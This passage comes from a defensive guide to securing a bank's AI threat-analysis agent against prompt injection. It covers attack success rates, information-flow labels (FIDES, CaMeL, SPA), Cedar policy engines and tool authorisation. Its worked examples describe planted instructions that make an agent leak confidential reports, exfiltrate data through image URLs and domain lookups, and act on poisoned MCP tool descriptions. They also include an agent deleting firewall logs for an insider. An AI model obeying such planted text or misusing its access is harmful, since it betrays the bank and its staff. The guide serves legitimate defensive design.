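| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The testers developed the browser attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them, so these attacks were not adaptive in the same way. Anthropic considers the coding tests harsher than real conditions, because a real attacker would not know the exact setup and repeated attempts might attract attention.

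When a request seems to involve risky cybersecurity work, Anthropic's classifier can pass it from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding tests, every successful attack came through the older model, and the stronger attacker had no success in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A bank analyst's questions about malware and criminal groups could well trigger the same classifier, so the bank might pay for the newer model but often get the older one's resistance to injection. The software should record which model answered each request, and the bank should run its own injection tests on both.

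Newer models have since appeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Each time the bank upgrades, it should check the figures for the exact version it uses.

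### Repeated attempts and tests with no successes

Suppose each injection attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. An attacker who plants text in the user-agent field of web requests can make 100 attempts in seconds.

Real attempts are not fully independent. In the older coding test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that same independent chance, a scenario would have less than one chance in 100 million of withstanding all 200 attempts, yet nine of the 40 scenarios did. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others, and repeating an attack in a hard one achieved little. The 63% figure is therefore only a rough guide, but a rate per attempt still understates the risk from an attacker who can try many times.

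A test in which every attack fails also leaves some uncertainty about the true success rate. If that rate were 1%, 300 independent attacks would all fail about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If all 300 fail, a tester can therefore put the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate at about 1%. For other test sizes, three divided by the number of independent attacks is a good approximation of this bound.

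When no attack succeeds in a test, the resulting upper bound on the success rate applies only to attacks like those tested. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent that replaces permission requests with automatic checks. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.4%. Ten runs of one scenario are not really independent, however, and counting only the 72 scenarios gives a bound of about 4%. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a new attack that never told the model to do anything harmful, and it succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample.

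Rehberger's attack was outside the range of attacks that the firm had tested, so it doesn't show that the arithmetic was wrong. The bank should use published attacks for routine checks after each software change, and also pay skilled people to attack its own setup with full knowledge of the defences. People should review a sample of the results, because models that grade such tests can be fooled. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

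### Protecting the verdict

Ordinary code can check some of the evidence behind a verdict. The bank can require the model to attach the exact source of each finding, including the record identifier, field name and value. For a finding that a machine contacted the domain's address, the code looks up the cited log record and checks that the address is there, which catches invented evidence.

A real quotation can still be misleading, so the software also needs to track who could have written each field. The table shows how this might work when the model labels the criminal group's domain as safe.

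| Evidence the model cites | Who controls the wording | Can it support "safe" without other evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the blog post | Anyone who publishes a web page | No |
| A user agent that names a security product | Whoever sent the request | No |
| An entry in the bank's offline copy of a reputation database | The company that compiles the database | Yes, if recent |
| A firewall record of how much data each machine sent | The bank's own equipment | No, because a small transfer can still be malicious |

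The same test should apply before the tool recommends a block. To catch omissions, the form should also list each suspicious fact from the original alert and require a finding on each.

Detection rules provide a separate check. A rule is fixed code that raises an alert when, for example, a machine contacts an outside address at exact ten-minute intervals. Planted text claiming that the traffic is approved does not affect the rule's result. If a rule flags traffic that the model classifies as benign, the software should keep the alert open and show the analyst both results. The absence of an alert is weaker evidence than an alert, because rules miss new kinds of attack.

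The model can raise a serious alert's priority, add evidence or recommend closing it, but it should never be able to close the alert without a person's approval. The severity should come from the detection rule and the importance of the affected machine. If the model could set the severity, an attacker might plant text that makes it downgrade the alert and then close it as minor.

The bank may let the tool close minor alerts and have analysts recheck a random sample. A 5% sample would catch any particular mistake only one time in 20. Sampling helps measure how often the tool is wrong, but is unlikely to stop an individual attack.

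### Why imperfect filters are worth keeping

Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks, although determined attackers can get past every filter they tested. Most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were unsophisticated. A bank might reasonably weigh this protection against the filters' cost and false alarms.

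Filters also increase the number of attempts a skilled attacker needs. In Anthropic's test with the stronger coding attacker, detectors reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80%. If attempts were independent, the attacker would need about eight on average, compared with about two without the detectors. The attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, but at the bank each failed attempt could leave a trace. Even a detector that caught 30% of attempts would have a 97% chance of raising at least one alarm over ten independent attempts.

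Those alarms help only if someone notices them among the false ones. The bank's software can group them by sender, website or network address, so ten alarms from one source stand out. An alarm can also be a lead. Text aimed at AI scanners helped Koi find a malicious package, and an injection in an employee's email suggests someone is targeting the bank.

A document that passes every filter should remain untrusted. A clean result from the detector should not give the blog post any more influence over `send_message` or `block_domain`. Software outside the model has to track where the text came from and enforce firm limits on those functions.

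## Tracking untrusted and confidential data through the agent

Information-flow control means carrying labels from inputs to everything derived from them, and checking those labels before data leaves or an action runs. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s for ordinary programs. In an agent, code outside the model keeps the labels and makes the checks, so planted text cannot change the result of a check even if it fools the model. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps.

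1. **Label each input.** An integrity label shows whether an item comes only from trusted sources. A confidentiality label lists who may read it.
2. **Combine the labels.** Whatever the model writes gets the combined label of everything in its context. One untrusted item makes the result untrusted, and only people entitled to read every item may read the result.
3. **Check before acting.** Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with the tool's rules. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.

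Step 2 is deliberately cautious because it assumes that every item in the context influenced every word the model writes. Engineers call a context "tainted" if it contains untrusted text.

### The condition for a tool call

Labels have an order. Untrusted is higher than trusted, and removing readers from a confidentiality label makes it higher. The symbol ⊑ means "is no higher than", so trusted ⊑ untrusted.

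Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state the condition formally. Suppose the context that produced a call has the label ℓ, and the call's arguments have the labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. The tool's policy sets a ceiling π₀ for the context and ceilings π₁ to πₙ for the arguments. The call may run only if:

ℓ ⊑ π₀, and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

Each argument in a tool call needs its own label because it can come from a different source than the context that produced the call. For example, the analyst may have chosen a message's recipient, while the message text summarises a web page. For a harmless read, the policy can set every ceiling to its highest level so that the call always runs.

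### Two basic policies

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out two policies that cover most uses of this condition, and Kolluri and colleagues later named them. The "trusted action" policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context. It can also require the action's arguments to be trusted. The "permitted flow" policy allows a tool to send data only if every recipient is entitled to read it.

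Under permitted flow, a prompt injection could still make the bank's tool send a misleading message to colleagues or block a harmless domain, but it could not make the tool send data to someone who is not entitled to it. Trusted action prevents a prompt injection from triggering the call. However, it lets the tool send restricted data to anyone while the context is trusted, on the assumption that the user wanted this, so a model that misread the request could also send that data to someone who is not entitled to it.

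The table shows what happens to a message under each combination.

| Rule for `send_message` | Untrusted context, entitled recipient | Untrusted context, other recipient | Trusted context, other recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted action only | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Permitted flow only | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Either is enough | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Both required | Refused | Refused | Refused |

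Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data if the call satisfies either policy, so users can deliberately share their own data more widely. This rule does not suit the bank's industry report, because the analyst has no authority to relax a TLP:AMBER+STRICT label. The bank should require `send_message` calls to satisfy both policies.

### The message to the outside address

The bank's instructions and the analyst's request are trusted. As the model reads the three documents, the label on its context changes as follows.

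| Latest item in the context | Integrity | Who may read what the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Blog post | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Industry report | Untrusted | Analyst, two responders, fraud manager |
| Internal logs | Untrusted | Analyst, two responders |

If the hidden instruction works, the model calls `send_message` to send the summary to the outside address. The call fails the trusted action policy because the context contains the blog post, and it fails permitted flow because the recipient is not one of the three permitted readers. Either failure blocks the call, so the software does not have to recognise the blog post as an attack.

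Permitted flow also blocks `lookup_domain`, which would send the domain name from the industry report to an outside company, so the analyst tool has to use the offline copy of the reputation database.

The tainted context also stops the tool from taking actions the analyst wants. It cannot post to the incident channel, even if everyone there is allowed to read the summary, and it could not block a domain even where PAP allowed it. To complete the task, the tool has to keep the blog post out of the context of the model that chooses its actions.

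### One model with tools and one without

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between them.

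To summarise an email, the privileged model requests it from the controller. The controller stores the email as `$VAR1` and passes only that name to the privileged model, which then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and shows it to the user. An instruction planted in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches a model that can take actions.

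Willison called the design "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model makes the rest of the design worthless.

### How FIDES hides and reveals data

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds labels to this pattern. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the context's label. If showing the field would raise the context's label, FIDES stores the field in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. The model still receives the other fields directly, so from a list of emails it might get the dates but not the subjects or the text.

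The main model can pass a variable to another tool without opening it. It can also query the second model about the contents, and the software stores the answer in a new variable with the same restrictions. Finally, it can open the variable, which Willison's privileged model could not do. Opening it adds the variable's label to the context and limits what the agent may do afterwards.

In some tasks, the main model's next step depends on information in untrusted text. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any of three emails requests a meeting. The main model has the second model check the emails for a request, and the software restricts the answer to yes or no. The main model reads that answer. If it is yes, the main model has the second model extract the date, time and participants into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool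 without reading it.

FIDES records the type of each answer in its label. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and a choice from eight options carries at most three, but free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore let a yes or no from an untrusted email influence an action while refusing free text, which could contain new instructions. The policy should also limit how many questions the model may ask, because 20 yes-or-no answers about the same document can distinguish about a million possibilities.

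An attacker may need to change only one bit of the output. If the main model uses the second model to check whether the criminal group's domain is malicious, and the second model reads the blog post, the hidden instruction could do this by turning a yes into a no. When deciding whether to block a domain, the bank should give the second model only evidence that the attacker could not have written, such as the entry in the offline reputation database. The answer then keeps a trusted label because the blog post was not an input.

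With FIDES, the tool can post to the incident channel. The analyst's request prompted the call and named the channel, so both the decision to send and the recipient are trusted. The summary is an untrusted variable. The bank can let `send_message` accept untrusted text but require that the decision and recipient be trusted and that every reader be entitled to see the text. The message is sent if the channel's only members are the analyst and the two responders.

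### CaMeL and plans fixed in advance

An attacker can change the values extracted from untrusted text even if the privileged model never reads that text. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes this flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers found in the original two-model pattern. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes makes the quarantined model, which extracts the address, return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker.

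DeepMind's CaMeL system turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks how values derive from one another. Each value carries labels called capabilities, which record its source and who may receive it. For example, before sending a document to an address taken from notes, the interpreter checks where the address came from. It can then require the address to match a known one or ask the user.

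FIDES stops the same attack with a policy that requires a trusted recipient. The systems differ mainly in how they handle unexpected results. CaMeL's main model cannot revise its plan after it sees a result, according to Kolluri and colleagues, whereas the model in FIDES can open a variable and change course, but doing so taints its context. Girrens and Wang (2026) add in *SPA* that CaMeL's policies can express conditions that comparing labels cannot, but its guarantees depend on someone writing each tool's policy correctly.

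A fixed plan suits a routine request, such as checking one named domain against a list of sources. It suits an open investigation less well, because the useful next step may be one nobody foresaw.

Both designs could also help the bank limit the data that outside model providers see. Willison points out that CaMeL's main model receives only the user's request, so its provider never gets the tool results. The second model has an easier job and could be a smaller one on the user's own hardware. The bank could therefore let an outside model plan the work while a local model reads the industry report. With FIDES, the bank would have to hide confidential fields as well as untrusted ones, which Costa and colleagues did not do in their tests.

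### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a public benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Testers can plant instructions in the emails, web pages and other data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues used an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has.

With no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent running GPT-4o. FIDES without the checks let through 21, about as many as a defence that discards unneeded tools at the start of each task. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either FIDES or the basic agent. AgentDojo's scoring still counted a few successes, but the researchers examined these by hand and discounted them. In some, the agent had requested a forbidden call and the software had blocked it.

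The test used one type of attack, which did not adapt to the defence. This matters less than it would in a test of a detector, because fixed rules would also refuse a more persuasive instruction. The result does depend on correct labels, which were close to perfect in this test. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, but a bank has no list of where attackers will plant text.

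The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it, averaged over the four settings.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic, with checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, with checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Under the same checks, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. Without checks, handling variables lowered task completion by 6.3 points with o1, according to the researchers, and by 23.7 points with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to use the second model. Both models are now old, and the gap between them suggests that newer models would lose less.

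For a buyer, the more important comparison is with an unprotected agent. FIDES with checks scored about 23 points lower than the basic agent without checks when using o1, and 34 points lower when using GPT-4o. The version tested did not include fixed-type answers, which might have recovered some of the loss.

Much of the loss was intentional, because many of the banking tasks involved reading a file and following the instructions in it, which the policies forbid. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of tasks required the agent to choose its actions based on the content of the data, compared with 5% in the office workspace.

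### Planning around the checks

FIDES does not give the model the policies, so the model may open a variable unnecessarily and then be blocked from using the tool it needs. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to avoid this. Prudentia gives the model the current labels and each tool's policy. Before opening a variable, the model must give a reason and list the calls it plans to make next.

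They measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without any human approval, using OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, FIDES needed 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia across the benchmark, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

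Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. But endorsement also removes the protection against anything harmful in the email. If the bank's analyst endorsed the blog post after reading it in a browser, the hidden instruction would become trusted too. For the analyst to see that instruction before endorsing the post, the approval screen would have to show the full text the model will receive.

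### Labels that last between requests

An agent that remembers earlier work can act on planted text days later. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice containing an attacker's account number, then asks it on Tuesday to pay the invoice. If the software has lost the label marking the account number as untrusted by then, the number looks like the agent's own reliable record.

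The SPA system writes a complete plan before any tool runs and checks the labels along every path through it. It stores each result with its label and a short description. For later requests, the planning model receives only the descriptions. If the plan uses a stored result, the software restores the original label along with the value.

Strict label checks can sharply reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Running on GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. With each task split into several requests, the figures were 62.5% and 35.3%. Most of the loss came from plans that passed data from an outside source to a tool that required trusted input.

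In return, the checks eliminated only four successful attacks out of 949 attempts on single requests, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped the rest. This result probably understates the checks' value, since Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack rarely tests stored data. A fixed plan would not stop a payment to a false account number, because the user did ask for the invoice to be paid.

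Other designs attach permanent labels to stored items. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) analyses one in which anything an agent saves after reading outside email stays labelled untrusted. If a later session retrieves it, that session loses access to risky tools. *MemLineage* (2026) describes labels on memory entries that could work beneath FIDES, and *Flowsh* (2026) keeps labels on files between commands.

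A designer has to choose how much each label covers. If everything from a session gets one label, a single web page makes the whole session's memory untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026) judges that unusable and instead labels each remembered item by its own sources. The software may then miss a source if an attacker writes text that obscures where a fact came from. The bank can reasonably label by item for facts that help an analyst search, but the tool should fetch fresh evidence before it blocks anything.

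### When the task is to follow an outside document

Analysts sometimes want a tool to follow instructions in untrusted text. For example, an analyst might ask the tool to carry out a software vendor's advice on a new attack, which lists addresses to search for and settings to change. Under the trusted action policy, the tool can read and summarise the advice but cannot change any settings.

The bank could have a person endorse the advice, or let the second model choose from a short list of approved responses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a verified signature on a document could justify looser limits. A signature would show that the vendor wrote the advice, but it might still quote an attacker's text.

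The second model could also call tools itself. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model that has read untrusted text do this if each call passes the label checks. At the bank, the second model could search the logs for addresses in the vendor's advice but could not block them.

Even without such requests, restrictions accumulate over a long investigation. One remedy is to find the items that influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe earlier research in which software identifies a smaller set of documents that produces a similar answer, then has the model write the answer again from those documents alone. The new answer therefore needs only those documents' labels.

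### Missing and mistaken labels

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Developers have to label their own data sources. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that FIDES treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, but the Microsoft documentation says it is treated as untrusted and public.

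The bank should test which default applies. Neither is safe for confidential data, because both treat unlabelled output as public. If someone forgot to label `query_logs`, permitted flow would let the tool send log records to any address. The bank can change the default so that unlabelled data is untrusted and stays inside the organisation. The software can also record labels without blocking anything, so the bank can find gaps before it turns enforcement on.

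A label can also be wrong because it covers too much. For a prototype with GitHub, Microsoft labelled content from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. The same rule would wrongly label the bank's logs as trusted, because only staff may read them but outsiders wrote the usernames and user agents in them. The bank should label those fields as untrusted and reserve the trusted label for values its own equipment produced, such as the time of a connection.

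Labels can track data more easily than they can track decisions based on that data. Suppose the tool queries an outside service only when the logs show that a bank machine contacted a suspicious domain. The query contains no log data, but anyone who sees it can infer that the contact took place. FIDES does not prevent such leaks. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing them would rule out nearly all outside calls after the agent had read anything confidential. SPA covers decisions within its plans by giving each conditional step the label of the data its condition depends on.

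*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) tests a tool that looks for influence that passes through paraphrases, decisions and memory. On the paper's own benchmark of 400 scenarios, the tool detected flows from untrusted sources to sensitive actions much better than FIDES. It works offline, after the agent has acted, so it can help the bank find missing labels but cannot stop a call.

### A false summary with a correct label

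The summary can be wrong even if every label is right. The second model reads the blog post, follows the hidden instruction and writes that the domain is safe. The main model passes this summary on without reading it, and the analyst is entitled to see it. This breaks no policy, because the tool has sent nothing outside the bank and changed nothing.

Costa and colleagues accept this limit. One of AgentDojo's attacks makes a travel assistant recommend a particular hotel, and they do not count it as a successful injection because it changes only the assistant's text. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) likewise argue that fixed rules outside the model are necessary to stop forbidden actions, but that planted text can still produce unsafe suggestions and authorised actions can still do harm.

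An analyst tool often produces only text. It could summarise each source in a separate context and show the integrity label beside each part, so the analyst would see that the claim about the domain comes only from a public web page. The label cannot show whether the claim is true, but this use of it is better than forbidding untrusted material in summaries, which would exclude the blog post and most other outside reporting on the group.

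The summary can also leak data when it appears on the screen. Willison describes planted text that makes a model add an image to its answer, with private data encoded in the image's web address. When the user's software loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server. The FIDES policies check tool calls and treat answers to the user as harmless, so the bank's display software should not load outside images and should allow links only to approved sites. Even then, the summary could persuade the analyst to copy a block of encoded text and paste it into an attacker's web page, which no label check can catch.

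## Authorising each tool call

A policy engine checks every tool call just before the software runs it. For a call that orders a block, it checks whether this analyst may order one and whether the tool needs that power for this request. Labels can stop the bank's tool from sending the summary outside the bank, but they can't be used to make either of these checks.

### Why a prompt cannot enforce a permission

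A rule in the tool's standing instructions cannot guarantee that the bank's tool will never block a domain without approval. The model would probably comply nearly every time, but the rule is only more text in its context, and a planted instruction may outweigh it. The model can also break the rule without an attacker, by misreading the request or inventing a domain name. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden".

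Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that a model affects the world only through the software that runs its tool calls, so the calls should be checked there. Programmers could instead write checks into each tool, but rules scattered across dozens of tools are hard to review, so AWS keeps them in one place, outside both the model and the tools.

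The prompt should still state the rules, so that a model that isn't allowed to block a domain can recommend the block in its summary instead of wasting a tool call.

### One call through the engine

Suppose the model finds the domain in the industry report and generates a call to `block_domain`. The software holds the call and sends a description of it to the policy engine.

| Field | Value | Who supplies it |
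|---|---|---|
| User | The analyst, role "threat analyst" | The bank's login system |
| Agent | The bank's analyst tool | The tool's own credential |
| Task | The analyst's request and the actions it covers | The software that accepted the request |
| Tool | `block_domain` | The model |
| Argument | The domain name | The model |
| Labels | TLP:AMBER+STRICT, PAP:AMBER, and whether the context is trusted | The software that tracks labels |

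The engine can rely on the fields that come from outside the model. In an AWS example, a shop offers a bulk discount only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter. The quantity comes from the model's call, so the engine can enforce limits on it but cannot confirm that the customer asked for it. For the same reason, the bank's model should never supply the user's name or the PAP label.

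AWS writes its rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language that it developed. A rule either permits or forbids, and it specifies a user, a tool and any conditions. One rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a refund only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. The engine combines all the rules as follows:

allow = (at least one "permit" rule matches) and (no "forbid" rule matches)

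The order of the rules makes no difference. The engine refuses every tool call by default, including calls to tools that nobody has listed, so the bank does not have to foresee every function that someone might later connect.

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so human approval needs a separate step. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes a workflow that pauses the call until a person responds or a time limit passes. At the bank, the engine refuses the block outright because the domain came from a PAP:AMBER report. It returns that reason to the model, which can tell the analyst to ask the report's source for permission.

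The engine has to make a new decision for each tool call. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a customer support agent that relied on cached decisions. After an attacker took over a scheduling component connected to it, the agent could reach account-management functions that should have required a check on every request. As with searches, an analyst who leaves the team should immediately lose the power to block domains, even during an investigation. If the engine is unavailable, the software should refuse the call.

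### Delegated rights

When the tool works for an analyst, it should have only the rights that the analyst, the tool's role and the current task all allow:

rights for this request = user's rights ∩ tool's rights ∩ task's rights

| Right | Analyst | Tool's role | This request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Post in the incident channel | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
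| Read the TLP:RED note | No | Yes, for its two recipients | Yes | **No** |
| Isolate a machine from the network | Yes | No | Yes | **No** |
| Email a supplier | Yes | Yes | No | **No** |

In this example, isolating a machine counts as part of the request because an analyst might reasonably want to do so after finding an infected computer, but the bank has decided that the tool may never isolate machines.

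The task's rights are the hardest to set. If the model infers them from the conversation, planted text could widen them. The bank's software should set them before the model reads any outside material, for example from a form on which the analyst selects the incident channel and ticks "may request a block".

AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a person from those started by a schedule, an alarm or another agent. The second kind has no user whose rights would limit its access, so the bank should give the tool itself a narrower role. For example, an agent that examines every new alert overnight might have read-only access.

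The tool proves its rights with a credential, which is data that other systems accept as proof of identity. A good credential for `query_logs` might name the analyst and the tool, cover only that function and expire after five minutes. The software should attach it after the engine allows the call and keep it out of the model's context, because anything in the context can end up in an answer. AWS warns against letting the agent take on the user's role. The agent then has all the user's permissions for the whole session, and the audit trail no longer distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's. The Australian guidance adds that an agent should not be able to change its own privileges.

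### What a shared administrator key would allow

Giving the tool one permanent administrator key for the bank's network equipment would save effort, but `block_domain` needs only one of the operations that key permits. The same key could open the firewall to an outside address, delete the firewall's logs or cut off a branch. It would work the same way whether a trainee or a senior analyst made the request. A thief could use it to bypass the policy engine until somebody noticed and replaced it. The equipment's logs would show only that the administrator had acted.

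In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, an organisation lets an agent install software updates and gives it write access across the file system. An insider who does not belong to the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. The deletion would have failed if the agent's rights had been limited to those the insider also held.

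### Sorting an analyst's tools by effect

The bank can set a starting rule for each kind of tool according to what a call does.

| Kind of tool | Examples | Main danger | Starting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal read | Searching reports or logs | Showing data to the wrong person | Allow, within the user's rights |
| Outside lookup | Checking a domain's reputation | Alerting the attacker or revealing what the bank is investigating | Allow if the labels permit |
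| Message | Email, chat, tickets | Disclosure, or misleading colleagues | Allow for entitled recipients the user named |
| Containment | Blocking a domain, isolating a machine | Stopping the bank's own business, or alerting the attacker | Ask a person |

A tool's name may not show what kind of tool it is, because its arguments can change what it does. `lookup_domain` might search an offline copy of a database, send the domain name to an outside company, or make a live query for the domain's current network address. The bank should make this choice an explicit argument so that a rule can refer to it. It should also avoid tools that can both read and make changes, such as a single `manage_domain` function, because one careless rule could permit both.

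Under PAP:AMBER, ANSSI's policy forbids any interaction with the attacker's systems, "even indirect", so a live query is not acceptable if it could reach the attacker's name server. The other two lookups are acceptable as long as the outside company keeps the search private.

The label also rules out blocking the domain. However, ANSSI allows PAP:AMBER information in detection software on workstations and production servers, as long as that software only raises alerts. The bank can therefore watch for further contact with the domain while it waits for permission to block it.

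### A policy for the bank

A short version of the bank's policy could read as follows. It applies to users with the role "threat analyst", and the task's rights further limit what it allows.

```
Refuse every call unless a rule below allows it.
A REFUSE rule overrides every other rule.

ALLOW search_reports and query_logs

ALLOW lookup_domain
  if it uses the offline copy

ALLOW lookup_domain
  if it searches an outside company's stored records
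  and that company may receive the domain name
  and every PAP label is AMBER, GREEN or CLEAR

ALLOW send_message
  if the analyst asked for it and named the recipient
  and everyone who will receive the text may read it

ASK A PERSON before block_domain
  if no untrusted text influenced the decision
  and every PAP label is GREEN or CLEAR

REFUSE block_domain
  if the domain is on the list of essential services
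```

No rule covers live queries, so the engine refuses them. The list of essential services protects domains the bank cannot do without, such as those of its payment processors.

The next table applies the policy to calls the model might make in the bank example. The second column shows what PAP:AMBER would permit if it were the only restriction.

| Call | PAP:AMBER alone | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
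| `search_reports` for the group | Permits | Allow | The search returns only what the analyst may read |
| `query_logs` for the domain | Permits | Allow | The search stays inside the bank |
| `lookup_domain`, offline copy | Permits | Allow | The domain name stays inside the bank |
| `lookup_domain`, outside company's records | Permits | Refuse | TLP:AMBER+STRICT does not let the company receive the name |
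| `lookup_domain`, live query | Forbids | Refuse | The query could reach the attacker |
| `send_message` to the incident channel | Not relevant | Allow | The analyst named the channel, and its three members may read the summary |
| `send_message` to the outside address | Not relevant | Refuse | The address came from the blog post, and its owner may not read the summary |
| `block_domain` | Forbids | Refuse | The attacker could notice |

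The engine needs both labels because PAP:AMBER permits the outside lookup but TLP:AMBER+STRICT does not. If the report's source agreed to let the reputation company receive the name, the lookup would go ahead, but the block would still fail. If the source changed PAP:AMBER to PAP:GREEN, the engine would send the block to a person.

### Permitted calls that do harm together

A rule that checks one call at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. Under the rule for refunds below $500, an agent could issue a customer ten refunds of $499, for a total of $4,990. Cedar is designed to evaluate each request without any record of earlier ones, which keeps its decisions fast and predictable, so the software around it has to keep the running total. AWS also recommends limiting how often an agent may call each tool.

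The bank's list of essential services would stop the tool from blocking a payment processor, but not from blocking 300 minor domains, even though that might leave a department unable to work. The bank could limit the tool to five blocks per investigation and require a new request for more.

An attacker could use lookups to leak data a little at a time. They might plant instructions for the model to look up invented names under a domain they own, each beginning with a fragment of the bank's logs. Every call would look like an ordinary domain check. Label tracking should catch this, since each name derives from confidential data. The software could also require every domain in an outside lookup to appear, exactly as written, in a document or log record that existed before the investigation.

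A broader remedy is to divide the work among agents so that no single agent can complete a harmful sequence of actions. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting, with clear boundaries between them. It also recommends rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For instance, the bank could withdraw `send_message` for the rest of an investigation after the engine blocks a message to an outside recipient. This would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but the analyst could still send the message by hand.

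### Changed and hostile tool descriptions

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A program called an MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of arguments. The agent's software fetches the list and puts it in the model's context so the model can choose which tools to call.

This lets whoever runs the server influence the model before it calls any tool. The description of a harmless currency converter could include an instruction to also send every message to a particular address "for compliance". The model might then misuse the bank's own `send_message` function without calling the converter. Even a description with no hidden instruction can distort the model's choices. According to the Australian guidance, agents select tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

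The guidance also warns of squatting, in which an attacker publishes a tool under a legitimate tool's name or a similar one. If the bank's rules identified tools by name alone, a fake tool called `lookup_domain` would get the real one's permissions. Each rule should therefore identify the server as well as the tool.

A server can also change after it passes the bank's review. When the bank approves a tool, its software can compute a hash of the tool's name, description and arguments. The software recomputes the hash whenever it fetches the tool list, and if the hash has changed, it withdraws the tool until someone reviews it. This check doesn't cover the server's code, so a server could start copying every domain it receives without changing the hash. For sensitive work, the bank should run the server itself from a fixed version of the code, or send the server only data that its operator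 is entitled to have.

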